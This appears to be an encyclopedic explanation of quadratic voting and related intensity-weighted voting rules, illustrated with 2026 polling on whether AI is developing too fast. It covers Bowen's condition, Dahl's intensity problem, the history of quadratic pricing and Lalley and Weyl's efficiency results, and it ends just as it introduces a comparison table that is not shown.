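# Quadratic voting and other intensity-weighted mechanisms for deciding how fast AI should advance

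## Majority votes and strength of preference on the speed of AI

The speed at which artificial intelligence (AI) advances is partly a public choice. Governments can subsidise, license or restrain the companies that build it, and voters can reward or punish governments for doing so. Faster development brings benefits such as new medicines and cheaper services sooner. It may also raise the risk of a catastrophe, because people have less time to learn how to control the systems they are building. By the autumn of 2026 the question had reached American national politics. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that even leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Donald Trump resisted one because he was concerned that China would gain an advantage.

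People differ both in how fast they want AI to advance and in how much the question matters to them, but an ordinary majority vote records only the first difference. It gives one vote each to someone who would give up a year's savings to change the result and someone who hardly cares. Economists and political scientists have designed several voting rules that let people put more weight behind the decisions they care about most. The best known is quadratic voting, under which the cost of casting votes on a question is the square of their number. The case for any such rule depends on how often, and how badly, majority voting goes wrong.

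### Willingness to pay and the efficient outcome

In this literature, intensity means how much a voter cares about getting one outcome rather than the other. The usual measure is willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to get the preferred outcome. This measure is imperfect because a dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, but it makes it possible to compare different people's stakes. If the amounts are positive for one side and negative for the other, every voter can be placed on a single line, with indifferent voters at zero.

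The median voter is the voter in the middle of that line. The median voter's side of zero has more than half the votes, so it wins under majority rule. The efficient outcome is the one with the greatest total value to all voters. The economists Casella and Sanchez use the same standard for ballot propositions in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, where the side that collectively values winning the most should win. With signed amounts, the efficient outcome is the side of zero on which their sum, or their mean, falls.

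Suppose that 100 people vote on two policies, A and B. Sixty prefer A, and each of them would pay $100 to get it. Forty prefer B, and each would pay $300. A wins by 60 votes to 40, even though B is the efficient outcome. A is worth 60 × $100 = $6,000 to its supporters, while B is worth 40 × $300 = $12,000 to its supporters. If preferences for B are counted as positive and preferences for A as negative, sixty voters have a value of −$100 and forty have a value of +$300. The median is −$100, which is why A wins, but the mean is ($12,000 − $6,000) / 100, or $60 per person in favor of B.

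A side payment shows what the voters have lost. Let each of the forty put in $225, which makes $9,000, enough to hand $150 to each of the sixty. If the group then adopts B, an A supporter has given up something worth $100 and received $150, while a B supporter has paid $225 for something worth $300. All 100 people are better off than they would be under A. A majority vote gives them no way to strike that bargain. (Efficiency as defined here does not require anyone to make the payments, and without them the sixty simply lose.)

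In one reading, A stands for "slower" and B for "faster". Sixty people are uneasy about AI and would each pay a modest sum to delay it. Forty would each pay three times as much for speed, perhaps because they are waiting for a treatment that AI research might produce. The vote slows AI down, although faster development would have had the greater total value. In the other reading, A stands for "faster" and B for "slower". Sixty people would like better products a little earlier, and forty fear for their trade or their children's lives. The vote speeds AI up, although slower development would have had the greater total value. The figures are the same in both readings, so the example doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

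The legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl, who advocate quadratic voting, give a more lopsided example of the same kind in *Voting Squared* (2015). In it, 10,000 residents value a new park at $100 each, while 11,000 would rather save the money, a preference worth only $2 to each of them. The majority blocks the park, which would have produced a net gain of $978,000.

A defender of majority rule can reply that equal citizens should have equal votes, and that today's loser will win tomorrow. Posner and Weyl grant that majority rule looks fair, but they do not think taking turns solves the problem. They imagine a series of public projects, each worth +100 to one group, +100 to a second and −300 to a third. Each project passes by two groups to one. If the groups rotate through the three positions, each is 100 worse off after three projects, even though every vote was fair and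 no group was singled out.

### Bowen's condition

A majority vote often finds the efficient outcome. The economist Bowen (1943), in *The Interpretation of Voting in the Allocation of Economic Resources*, asked how a community could use votes to decide on social goods, which its members enjoy in common and cannot buy individually. His condition was that voters' valuations be spread symmetrically around their centre. The median valuation then equals the mean, because every voter above the centre has a counterpart equally far below it. A proposal wins a majority when the median valuation is positive and is efficient when the mean is positive, so under symmetry the majority chooses the efficient outcome.

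Suppose five voters have stakes of −$240, −$140, −$40, +$60 and +$160, where negative amounts favor A and positive amounts favor B. The median and mean are both −$40, so A wins three votes to two and is also the efficient outcome. If only the last voter's stake changes, from $160 to $660, the median is still −$40 and A still wins three to two, but the mean rises to +$60, so B becomes the efficient outcome.

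Skew by itself does not produce a wrong decision, since the mean has to end up on the other side of zero from the median. For a two-way vote there is an exact threshold. If *m* voters in the majority would pay *a* each on average, and *n* voters in the minority would pay *b* each on average, the majority's choice is inefficient when

*n* × *b* > *m* × *a*, or equivalently *b*/*a* > *m*/*n*.

In a 60 to 40 vote, the losing option is the efficient one only if the minority cares more than 1.5 times as much per head as the majority. In the example it cares three times as much. Had the forty been willing to pay only $140 each, A would have been both the winner and the efficient outcome. The ratio has to exceed about 1.04 at 51 to 49, and nine at 90 to 10. Modest differences in intensity can therefore make the losing option the efficient one when a vote is close, though the two sides' totals may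 then also be nearly equal, in which case little is lost either way.

The formula uses only averages, so it ignores how much preferences vary in strength within each group. The forty B supporters' total would still be $12,000 if thirty-nine of them would pay $100 each and the last would pay $8,100. Anyone who thinks that one person's stake should not outweigh the wishes of sixty others is objecting to total value as a standard, and a better voting rule will not resolve that objection.

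Preferences about AI's speed could easily have long tails in both directions. Some people believe that rushing could kill everyone they love, and others have an illness that faster research might cure in time. Bowen's condition holds only if the tails match, and there is no general reason why they should. The condition also matters when voters choose among many possible speeds. If each voter likes a speed less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting settles on the median voter's favourite. *Political resource allocation, controlled agendas, and the status quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) traces this result to Bowen and to later work by Duncan Black.

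### Dahl's problem of intensity

The classic statement of this difficulty in political theory is Robert Dahl's *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), which calls it the problem of intensity. As Casella and Sanchez summarise him, Dahl held that an intense minority ought to be able to prevail over an indifferent majority, for both ethical and practical reasons, but only if the minority really is intense and the majority really is indifferent. Without that condition, a rule that lets any minority block any majority would protect people who merely wanted their own way just as much as people with a great deal at stake.

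Dahl doubted that a workable provision of this kind existed, because outsiders cannot easily observe how strongly people feel and somebody has to decide when a case qualifies. He also concluded that neither judicial review nor the equal representation of states in the Senate protects intense minorities, though people often credit these parts of the American constitution with doing so. The Senate gives extra weight to people in small states whether or not they care about the issue being decided. Posner and Weyl extend the complaint to supermajority rules and most other checks on majorities. These give minorities too little power or too much, because none of them adjusts that power to the strength of the minority's interest in the particular decision.

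The problem hardly arises in small groups. Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, begin with two couples deciding how to spend the evening after dinner. Three of the four have mild preferences. The fourth, Mr. Smith, who is tired and could not concentrate on bridge, has a strong one. The others can see how he feels, and they lose little by giving way. Voters in a national electorate cannot see how strongly the others feel in this way.

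Some ancient assemblies came closer to measuring strength of preference than a modern ballot does. Posner and Weyl note that citizens in Sparta voted by shouting, and judges shut in a nearby house decided which shout was the loudest. The volume reflected both how many people were shouting and how much they cared, but people with no strong opinion could shout too. Posner and Weyl suggest that shouting in front of one's neighbours may have discouraged this, a restraint that a secret ballot removes.

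A milder view is that ordinary politics already responds to intensity. Anckar, in *Intensitet och antecipation*, agrees that majority rule treats unequal intensities as equal and that no proper method exists for correcting this, but argues that the democratic process is still somewhat sensitive to intensity, provided that participants correctly anticipate one another's reactions. A legislator who expects one side to be furious and the other indifferent will take that into account. How well this works for AI would depend on whether politicians can foresee the reactions of the people with the most at stake, which they may not be able to do.

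### What a poll on AI's speed counts

The nearest thing to a national vote on the speed of AI is a poll of 2,140 American adults that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research conducted between 24 and 28 September 2026. It asked whether AI technology in the United States is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% chose too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and that 8% chose too slowly. Ortutay and Sanders put the share answering "about right" at 27%. The margin of sampling error was plus or minus 2.9 percentage points, so there is little doubt that a majority of American adults thought the pace too fast.

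Treating these answers as votes requires some assumptions, because a person who finds the pace too fast has not said how much slower it should be or what they would give up to slow it. Suppose the choice were between slowing down and keeping the present pace, everyone who answered "too fast" would vote to slow down, and the other 35% would vote against. The table gives three invented sets of stakes for 99 such voters, all of which fit the poll equally well.

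| Each of the 64 would pay, to slow down | Each of the 35 would pay, to keep the pace | Total for slowing down | Total for keeping the pace | Efficient outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $6,400 | $3,500 | Slow down |
| $100 | $300 | $6,400 | $10,500 | Keep the pace |
| $300 | $100 | $19,200 | $3,500 | Slow down |

The majority's choice here would be efficient unless the smaller side cared more than about 1.8 times (64/35) as much per person. The poll does not show whether it did. The same threshold would apply if 64% had wanted AI to go faster and 35% had not.

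The interviews that accompanied the results give some idea of how much strength of feeling can vary within a single category. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running day and night and taking jobs, including his own. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old in New Mexico, listed some ordinary worries about the technology and added that its speed "doesn't really bother me". A simple count gives the two equal weight, as it would an indifferent respondent and a patient hoping for a cure if both answered "too slow".

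Pollsters can ask how strongly people feel, and on other subjects they do. In the same September poll, AP-NORC (2026) found that 15% of adults strongly approved of President Trump's performance and 15% somewhat approved, while 18% somewhat disapproved and 51% strongly disapproved. Half of those who approved felt strongly, compared with roughly three-quarters of those who disapproved. Labow reports the answers on AI's speed without any such grading. Graded answers would help, but they wouldn't show whether one person's strong feeling is worth twice another's mild one or fifty times as much.

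Poll questions about the importance of AI's risks do not directly measure how strongly people prefer one speed of AI progress to another. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of respondents concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) put the share who call AI's risks very serious at 53% among Democrats and 29% among Republicans. The intensity that matters for a vote is how much better a person considers one outcome than the other. Someone who expects both great danger and great benefit from faster AI may think they nearly balance, and so would give up very little to get one speed rather than the other. Someone who expects modest danger and modest benefit may still have a clear preference and a large stake, for instance a job that depends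 on the result.

Some respondents may have no settled preference. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% of respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% at about the right pace and 2% too slowly, while 16% were not sure. In the AP-NORC results seven months later, almost no one was unsure. Opinion may have firmed up in between, or some unsure people may have picked an answer because they were asked for one. In a majority vote, someone with such a weak preference can cancel out the vote of someone whose livelihood is at stake.

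A survey could ask people how many dollars they would give up for the speed they prefer. Respondents who won't have to pay can name any figure, and if they expect the totals to decide policy, both sides have a reason to exaggerate.

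## How quadratic voting works

Quadratic voting discourages people from exaggerating how strongly they feel by charging more for each extra vote than for the one before it. People pay in dollars in the money version, while in the credit version everyone gets an equal budget of credits that they can spend only on votes.

### The procedure

With the refund that the theory adds, the money version that Posner and Weyl describe has four steps.

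1. Each voter privately picks a side and a number of votes, which can be zero or a fraction.
2. The voter pays the square of that number in dollars. One vote costs $1, two cost $4, three cost $9, and a tenth of a vote costs a cent. Voters on the losing side pay too.
3. The organisers add up the votes on each side, and the larger total wins.
4. The organisers return the receipts to the voters. In the formula that Tideman and Plassmann (2016), in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, set out, each voter receives an equal share of what everyone else paid.

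Each voter's refund excludes their own payment so that it doesn't discount their votes. If 100 voters split all the receipts equally, someone who bought three votes for $9 would get back 9 cents of their own money. This discount shrinks as the electorate grows.

Under quadratic voting, the total price in dollars is the square of the number of votes bought. Four votes cost $16, with the first adding $1, the second $3, the third $5 and the fourth $7. Early coverage confused this point. The Dish's *Buying Votes Directly* (2012) quoted the economist Steven Levitt, who charged $1 for the first vote, $4 for the second, $9 for the third and $16 for the fourth, or $30 for all four. Levitt's total grows roughly with the cube of the number of votes, which would change who wins.

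### How many votes a person buys

Suppose a voter would pay *x* dollars to get the preferred outcome and believes that each extra vote raises the chance of getting it by *p*. This chance is the vote's pivotality. Buying *v* votes is then worth *pxv* on average and costs *v*², so the voter chooses *v* to maximise

*pxv* − *v*².

The refund does not appear in this expression because it depends only on other people's payments. The derivative is *px* − 2*v*, and it equals zero when

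*v* = *px*/2.

People keep buying votes until the next fraction of a vote costs as much as it is worth to them. Each extra vote is worth the same amount, *px*, but its price rises in proportion to the number already bought, so someone with three times the stake buys three times as many votes.

In the earlier example, sixty of the 100 voters would pay $100 each for policy A and forty would pay $300 each for policy B. If everyone believes that a vote has a 2% chance of changing the result (*p* = 0.02), one vote is worth $2 to an A supporter and $6 to a B supporter.

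| Votes bought | Cost | Expected gain less cost, $100 stake | Expected gain less cost, $300 stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 | $5 |
| 2 | $4 | $0 | $8 |
| 3 | $9 | −$3 | $9 |
| 4 | $16 | −$8 | $8 |

Each A supporter does best by casting one vote, and each B supporter by casting three. B wins by 120 votes to 60, although A would have won an ordinary ballot by 60 to 40. Economists call this a minority victory because the smaller group won by casting more votes per person. Here it is also the efficient outcome. If A means "slower" and B means "faster", quadratic voting has sped AI up against the wishes of a majority with less at stake. If the labels are reversed, it has slowed AI down.

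The sixty A supporters paid $1 each and the forty B supporters paid $9 each, for a total of $420, or $4.20 per voter when shared equally. (If each voter's own payment is left out of their share, an A supporter gets $4.23 and a B supporter $4.15.) An A supporter therefore gains only about $3.20 in cash after losing something worth $100, whereas the side payment described earlier gave each of them $150. Quadratic voting can find the outcome that makes such a bargain possible, but it does not arrange the side payments.

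The same reasoning works for any set of stakes. If every voter buys *px*/2 votes, with positive votes for B and negative votes for A, the total is *p*/2 times the sum of everyone's signed stakes. The vote total therefore has the same sign as the sum of the stakes, so the side with more total value at stake wins. The size of *p* doesn't affect which side wins. At *p* = 0.002, each purchase would be a tenth as large, B would win by 12 votes to 6, and a B supporter would pay 9 cents for 0.3 of a vote.

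Quadratic voting doesn't require people to state their true willingness to pay. A person with $300 at stake spends $9 in one case and 9 cents in the other. Tideman and Plassmann point out that older schemes were designed to make people announce their actual valuations, whereas quadratic voting only needs everyone to announce the same fraction of their valuation.

### Why the price is the square

If votes were sold at a fixed price instead, people might not buy them in proportion to how much they care. Suppose a vote costs $3. Each A supporter values it at $2 and buys none, while each B supporter values it at $6 and wants as many as possible as long as *p* stays at 0.02. The Big Questions' *Quadratic Voting* (2018), an introductory blog post for general readers, makes the same objection: someone who cares twice as much should get twice as many votes, but at a fixed price that person may buy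 many and the other voter none.

A lower fixed price does not help. As people buy more votes, one more vote becomes less likely to change the outcome, and the person with the largest stake is the last one still willing to pay. If one of the sixty A supporters had $301 at stake instead of $100, that person could keep buying after all forty B supporters had stopped and win the decision for A, even though the stakes would total $6,201 for A and $12,000 for B. *Democracy Undone* (Casella and Turban, 2014) reports a similar result for a market where voters trade their existing votes at a common price. In equilibrium, only the voter with the strongest preference on each side wants to buy votes, and each seeks enough to control a majority alone.

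A price that climbs too steeply gives strong preferences too little weight. Under a cubic price, the cost of an extra vote grows with the square of the number already bought, so people buy votes in proportion to the square root of their stakes. If the organisers set the price so that the 60 A supporters still buy one vote each, the 40 B supporters, who have three times the stake, buy only about 1.73 each. B still wins, by about 69 votes to 60, even though it has twice as much total value at stake, and it would lose if its supporters' stakes were somewhat smaller.

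The next table varies the stakes of the 40 B supporters and the exponent in the price formula. In every row, the organisers scale the price so that each of the 60 A supporters buys one vote, and B therefore needs more than 60 votes to win.

| Cost of *v* votes rises with | B's votes, $140 stakes | B's votes, $200 stakes | B's votes, $300 stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v* to the power 1.5 | 78 | 160 | 360 |
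| *v* squared | 56 | 80 | 120 |
| *v* cubed | 47 | 57 | 69 |
| *v* to the power 4 | 45 | 50 | 58 |
| Efficient outcome | A | B | B |

Only the quadratic price picks the side with the larger total stakes in all three columns. With an exponent of 1.5, B wins when its stakes are $140 each, although they total $5,600 against A's $6,000, so the intense side gets too much weight. Under the cubic price, A wins even when B's stakes are $200 each and total $8,000, so the larger side gets too much weight. Quadratic voting does not generally favour minorities. In the $140 column, the majority's choice is efficient and it wins.

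*Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2018) proves that this holds beyond particular examples. Quadratic prices are the only ones that pick the side with the greater total value for any number of voters, any set of stakes and any level of pivotality, provided that all voters agree on the pivotality. Votes have to be proportional to stakes, so the cost of each extra vote has to rise linearly from zero, which makes the total cost quadratic. Charging $5 or 5 cents times the square of the number of votes would work equally well, because everyone's purchases would change by the same factor.

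### A family of rules between counting heads and counting stakes

Eguia and Xefteris (2021), in *Implementation by Vote-Buying Mechanisms*, worked out what the other prices achieve. If *v* votes cost

*v* to the power 1 + 1/*r*,

then in a large electorate the winner is almost always the side with the larger sum of stakes, after each stake has been raised to the power *r*. Setting *r* = 1 gives the quadratic price and the ordinary sum of stakes. Setting *r* = ½ gives the cubic price and the sum of their square roots.

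As *r* goes to zero, the price rises so steeply that everyone buys nearly the same number of votes, and the result approaches majority rule. As *r* grows without limit, the price approaches a fixed charge per vote, and the outcome depends on the voter with the most intense preference. In one of Eguia and Xefteris's examples, a quarter of the population has ten times as much at stake as everyone else. This minority wins if the exponent in the price is below about 3.1; otherwise the majority wins.

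The price does not have to be an exact power of *v* for this to hold. In a large electorate each person buys very few votes, so only how the price behaves near zero matters. Eguia and Xefteris measure this by the price's elasticity, the percentage by which the cost rises when the number of votes rises by 1%. The quadratic price has an elasticity of 2, and any price whose elasticity approaches 2 near zero leads to the same decisions in a large enough electorate. They tried a trigonometric price with this property on 10,000 voters. About three-quarters of the voters had stakes near 1 on one side, and the rest had stakes near 10 on the other. The trigonometric price selected the option with the greater total value more than 99.5% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for the quadratic price and less than 0.01% for majority voting.

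Quadratic voting relies on most people making tiny purchases of votes. If taking part also requires any fixed fee or effort, such as an hour spent registering, most of these purchases are no longer worthwhile. Eguia and Xefteris find that in a large society, only those with the greatest willingness to pay would then vote.

Someone who dislikes total value as a standard might still want a rule from this family. In the earlier case, thirty-nine B supporters have $100 each at stake and the fortieth has $8,100. Under the quadratic price, the fortieth person buys 81 times as many votes as anyone else, so B wins by the equivalent of 120 votes to 60. Under the cubic price, that person buys only nine times as many, and B loses by 48 to 60. The cubic rule limits the influence of one person with intense preferences, but its outcome has $6,000 less total value. Whether the limit justifies that loss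 is an ethical question outside the theorem. The stakes are also measured in money, so they depend partly on wealth.

### The history of quadratic pricing

Quadratic voting came out of an older problem in economics. In 1954 Paul Samuelson set out the conditions for providing public goods efficiently, then argued that no community should expect to meet them, since each person could gain by misreporting how much the goods were worth to them. Tideman and Plassmann trace how economists responded with proposals to charge people for the effects of their reports on everyone else.

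Edward Clarke proposed one such charge in 1971. People state how much they would pay, the option with the larger total wins, and anyone whose statement changed the result pays what the change cost the others. In the earlier example, the five voters had stakes of −$240, −$140, −$40, +$60 and +$660. B wins by $300, but without the last voter A would have won by $360, so that voter pays $360 and the other four pay nothing. Each person acting alone does best by stating their true value. The organisers cannot hand the actual receipts back, because people would then misstate their values to increase their share.

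In 1979 Kenneth Arrow, and separately Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, showed how to make payments and receipts sum to zero by charging people for the harm they should expect to cause others instead of the harm they do cause. In a large electorate, this charge is proportional to the square of the stake a voter announces. An announced stake of *X* changes the result only if everyone else's stakes add up to a net amount between zero and *X* on the other side. If every amount in that range is about equally likely, the chance of changing the result is proportional to *X*, and the average loss to the others when it changes is *X*/2, so the expected harm is proportional to *X*².

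By then economists had already arrived at quadratic prices in a different way. Ledyard and Groves (1977), in *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods*, designed a tax that makes it in people's interest to reveal their preferences, even though they are free to understate them. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, credit them with first suggesting quadratic pricing for collective decisions. The 1977 tax was designed for choosing the quantity of a public good, such as the size of a park, and assumed that participants knew one another's preferences.

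In a 1979–80 discussion paper, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser replaced money with points. As Tideman and Plassmann describe it, the government proposes a quantity of each public good, and citizens spend a fixed stock of points to move those quantities up or down. Each movement equals the square root of the points spent on it. Someone with 100 points could move one quantity by 10, or spend 64 points on one and 36 on another to move them by 8 and 6. The government then revises its proposal and repeats the process until the requested changes cancel out. Under ordinary point voting, where influence rises one for one with points, people almost always do best to put all their points on a single issue. The square root rule gives them a reason to spread their points according to how much they care about each issue.

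Neither scheme dealt with a choice between two options, as in a referendum. Glen Weyl proposed quadratic prices for that case in 2012. Goeree and Zhang's *Electoral Design* (2012) independently proposed a bidding rule with quadratic costs and a refund equal to the average of other people's payments. Their *One Man, One Bid* (2016) derived this rule as the limit of the expected-harm charge in a large electorate. Their version makes people bid their true stakes, but to set the price, the organisers must know the number of voters and how widely the stakes vary. Weyl's version doesn't need that information, but it only makes votes proportional to stakes.

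Goeree and Zhang also proved that almost every voter in a large electorate expects to do better under their rule than under majority voting, once refunds are included. The proof covers cases in which nobody can tell beforehand which side places more total value on winning. The result concerns averages before the vote, so people can still be worse off under the new rule in a particular decision, as the sixty A supporters are.

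More recent work goes beyond two options, which matters for a question like the speed of AI, where many policies are possible. *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers* (Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) studies a procedure in which people can support or oppose each alternative as strongly as they like and pay the rest of the group the square of the strength they express. The sums of these strengths decide the outcome.

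### The assumption of equal pivotality

The argument for quadratic pricing depends on every voter seeing the same *p*. Lalley and Weyl call this price-taking, by analogy with shoppers who treat the price of bread as given, and they trace it to articles on point voting by Dennis Mueller in 1973 and Charles Laine in 1977. If voters disagree about *p*, the votes they buy reflect their beliefs about it as well as their stakes.

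Suppose the sixty A supporters think a vote has a 5% chance of changing the result, while the forty B supporters still think the chance is 2%. Each A supporter now buys 2.5 votes, and A wins by 150 to 120 although nobody's stake has changed. In this example, A wins whenever its supporters' estimate is more than twice that of B's supporters. Mistakes unrelated to people's stakes or sides affect the result less in a large electorate because they tend to average out.

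The assumption is also only an approximation for people who buy many votes. At *p* = 0.02, the B supporter with $8,100 at stake should buy 81 votes for $6,561, but 81 votes at two percentage points each would raise the chance of winning by 162 points, which is impossible. The value of an extra vote must therefore fall at some point as that voter buys more. Lalley and Weyl show that, in equilibrium, the chance of an extra vote changing the outcome is not exactly equal across voters, though in large electorates it is nearly equal for most of them.

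## When quadratic voting picks the outcome people value most

The chance that a vote changes the result depends on how many votes other people buy, and they are making the same calculation. Lalley and Weyl found that when all voters anticipate one another correctly, this chance is not quite equal for everyone, but the share of value lost to wrong decisions still falls to zero as the electorate grows.

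### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem applies to a choice between two options, under these assumptions:

- Each voter's signed stake is an independent random draw from the same distribution, which has a largest possible stake on each side.
- Everyone knows this distribution and their own stake, but nobody knows anyone else's stake.
- Stakes are private, meaning that a voter's stake would not change if the voter learned what other people know. This rules out disagreements about facts.
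- Everyone takes part, cares only about the outcome and money, and buys votes without coordinating with others.
- A near-tie gives neither side a complete victory.

The last assumption is that the outcome is smoothed, so a tiny change in the vote total never flips it completely. For instance, a very close vote might lead to a recount or force the winners to compromise. Lalley and Weyl adopted smoothing mainly because it makes the mathematics manageable. They expect the same results under a sharp cutoff but have not proved them.

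The theorem describes an equilibrium in which people with equal stakes buy equal numbers of votes. In equilibrium, nobody can expect to gain by buying a different number of votes, given how everyone else behaves. At least one such equilibrium always exists, and if there are several, the theorem applies to all of them.

Lalley and Weyl measure a rule's failures by its expected inefficiency, the share of attainable value it is expected to lose. A rule that always picks the efficient outcome scores 0, a rule that always picks the other one scores 1, and a coin toss scores ½. Large mistakes count for more than small ones. If a rule gets nine decisions worth $1 million each right and a tenth worth $3 million wrong, its inefficiency is 3/12, or 25%, although only 10% of its decisions were wrong. Under quadratic voting, expected inefficiency goes to zero as the number of voters, *N*, increases.

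### When the stakes balance

How voters behave depends on whether the distribution of stakes favours one side. In the simpler case it favours neither, so the average stake is zero and chance determines which side has more at stake in the actual electorate. Lalley and Weyl note that some elections may roughly fit this case because candidates adjust their positions until support is evenly balanced.

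In this case people buy votes almost exactly in proportion to their stakes, and each person's purchase shrinks in proportion to *N* to the power −1/4. The exponent follows from the chance that one more vote matters. If everyone buys *b* votes per dollar at stake, the random variation in the vote total is proportional to *b*√*N*. Wider variation makes a total close to zero less likely, so the chance that one more vote matters is proportional to 1/(*b*√*N*). People choose *b* in proportion to that chance, so *b*² is proportional to 1/√*N*, and *b* is proportional to *N* to the power −1/4.

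With 10,000 voters and typical stakes of about $200 on either side (a standard deviation of $200), one more vote would have about a 0.6% chance of changing the result. Someone with $200 at stake would buy 0.63 of a vote for 40 cents. With 16 times as many voters, the same person would buy half as much, 0.32 of a vote, for 10 cents.

Votes are not perfectly proportional to stakes, because a person who buys more votes slightly changes how likely a tie is. The hard part of the proof is showing that these distortions become negligible compared with the random variation in stakes. Lalley and Weyl conjecture that the remaining inefficiency is about the squared skewness of the distribution of stakes divided by 16*N*, so it would be greater for lopsided distributions than for symmetric ones.

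In a 2015 draft, Lalley and Weyl estimated the inefficiency of quadratic voting in a model based on California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage, adjusted so that the two sides' stakes balance. The estimate was 4.5% for a community of 101 people and 0.0045% for a city of 100,001. More precise computer calculations suggested that such estimates are two to three times too high for groups of moderate size.

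### When one side has more at stake

The distribution of stakes usually favours one side, since exact balance would be a coincidence. Suppose a million people vote and stakes average $60 per person in favour of option B, as in the earlier example. Most A supporters have $100 at stake and most B supporters have $300, but a handful of people have much more, up to $10,000. B's total advantage is about $60 million, so B is almost certainly the efficient outcome.

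If people bought votes on the same scale as in the balanced case, B would win by so much that nobody would see any point in buying votes. If they bought almost none, a single A supporter could overturn the result for a few dollars. The margin has to settle somewhere in between, and the A supporters with the most at stake determine where.

In this theory, an extremist is a voter whose stake is so large that it is worth buying enough votes to swing the result alone. The word refers only to the size of the stake. A potential extremist here has a very large stake in speed if B means slower AI development, or in delay if B means faster development.

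Under a sharp cutoff, someone with a stake of *X* dollars would pay at most *X* to change the outcome, which buys √*X* votes. A margin of *M* votes therefore deters everyone if *M*² is at least the largest stake on the losing side. In the example, that stake is $10,000, so the margin must be at least 100 votes.

The margin cannot stay far from this level in either direction:

- If B were expected to win by only 50 votes, any A supporter with more than $2,500 at stake would gain by buying enough votes to overturn the result. B's supporters would see a real danger of losing and buy more votes.
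- If B were expected to win by 150 votes, overturning the result would cost $22,500, which is more than anyone would pay. Votes would be practically worthless, so B's supporters would buy fewer.

With smoothing, an extremist who pushes the total *w* votes past zero secures only a fraction *q* of a complete victory, and *q* rises with *w*. The extremist gains *qX* and pays (*M* + *w*)². The margin settles where the person with the largest stake would only just break even at the best choice of *w*. If the range of inconclusive totals is wide enough, no choice of *w* is worthwhile, so no extremists appear.

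Quadratic prices make it very cheap for a crowd to outvote one person. A million people together produce this 100-vote margin, so each buys very little, on the order of 1/*N* votes. A B supporter with $300 at stake buys about one two-thousandth of a vote. The entire electorate spends about 12 cents, whereas a single extremist would have to spend $10,000 to cancel the margin.

People buy even these tiny amounts only if there is some chance that their votes will matter. Without an extremist, B's margin in the example almost never differs from 100 by more than a vote or two, so a tie is practically impossible. The result can be close only if an extremist is present. Ordinary voters buy votes in proportion to the chance of a close result, and their purchases are of order 1/*N*, so the chance that an extremist is present must also be of order 1/*N*.

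Only people whose stakes are almost exactly at the maximum become extremists. With *N* voters, the chance that any given voter is an extremist is of order 1/*N*². The chance of at least one extremist is therefore of order 1/*N*, and the chance of two or more is far smaller.

When an extremist does appear, the wrong side usually wins, and this accounts for nearly all of the inefficiency. Lalley and Weyl's 2015 draft reports an approximate formula for expected inefficiency, which is the largest possible stake on the losing side divided by the net total at stake. In the example, this is $10,000 / $60 million, or about 0.017%. Expected inefficiency falls as the electorate grows, because the net total increases while the largest possible stake stays the same.

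The formula is not useful for small groups, where one person's stake can be a large part of the total. The theoretical bounds are almost uninformative for electorates of fewer than about 50 people. Weyl solved a range of such cases by computer and found none with inefficiency above 4%.

### Very large stakes

The theorem's assumptions are strict, and *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl 2015) examines what happens when they fail. Weyl relied on approximate calculations instead of full proofs. He was at least 90% confident in the results he labelled claims and about 75% confident in those he labelled conjectures. He was also an interested party, since he and Posner had helped found a company to sell versions of quadratic voting.

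One assumption is that no stake can exceed a fixed maximum. Many real quantities, including incomes, have fat tails, in which very large values are rare but not negligible. In a tail with an index of 3, stakes twice as large are eight times as rare. If stakes have such a tail, a larger electorate is likely to contain larger individual stakes, so the margin needed to deter extremists keeps rising as the electorate grows.

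Quadratic voting still becomes efficient as the number of voters, *N*, grows, but more slowly than when stakes are bounded. With a tail index of *a* on the losing side, inefficiency falls roughly as *N* to the power −(*a* − 1)/(*a* + 1). For an index of 3, which Lalley and Weyl consider a reasonable approximation to American incomes, this is 1/√*N* instead of 1/*N*, so cutting inefficiency to a tenth takes 100 times as many voters instead of ten times as many. They estimate that inefficiency could be several percentage points even with many thousands of voters, but would be negligible with millions.

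This matters for a vote on AI because a few people on either side could have far more at stake than everyone else. A national vote would have enough voters to keep the resulting inefficiency small, but a vote within one company or professional body might not.

### Uncertainty about how other people feel

The theorem also assumes that everyone knows the distribution of stakes. Unless the stakes balance exactly, everyone in a large electorate would then already know which outcome is efficient, and a vote would hardly seem necessary. Weyl therefore considered cases in which people are unsure how many voters support each side.

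A person's own preference is then weak evidence about everyone else's. People who favour the side expected to lose tend to think the contest is closer than their opponents do, so they think a vote is more likely to matter and buy more votes for the same stake. This underdog effect, which Weyl takes from David Myatt's work on ordinary elections, shifts the result toward the side expected to have less at stake.

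One of Weyl's models shows how large the shift can be. Suppose everyone has the same amount at stake, so the efficient outcome is whatever most people want. B's support is uncertain but expected to be 60%. Under quadratic voting, B needs about 55% support to win, because an A supporter buys about 22% more votes than a B supporter. If B's actual support is 53%, quadratic voting picks A, although B is the efficient outcome and would win under majority rule.

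The effect limits itself because it would reverse if it became strong enough to turn the expected winner into the expected loser. Weyl tried more than 100 versions of this model and never found that quadratic voting was more than 5% inefficient, though he has no general proof that the inefficiency must stay this small. The inefficiency disappeared as the uncertainty did, so large polls before the vote should help.

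The table compares the two rules in several of Weyl's examples, all for very large electorates.

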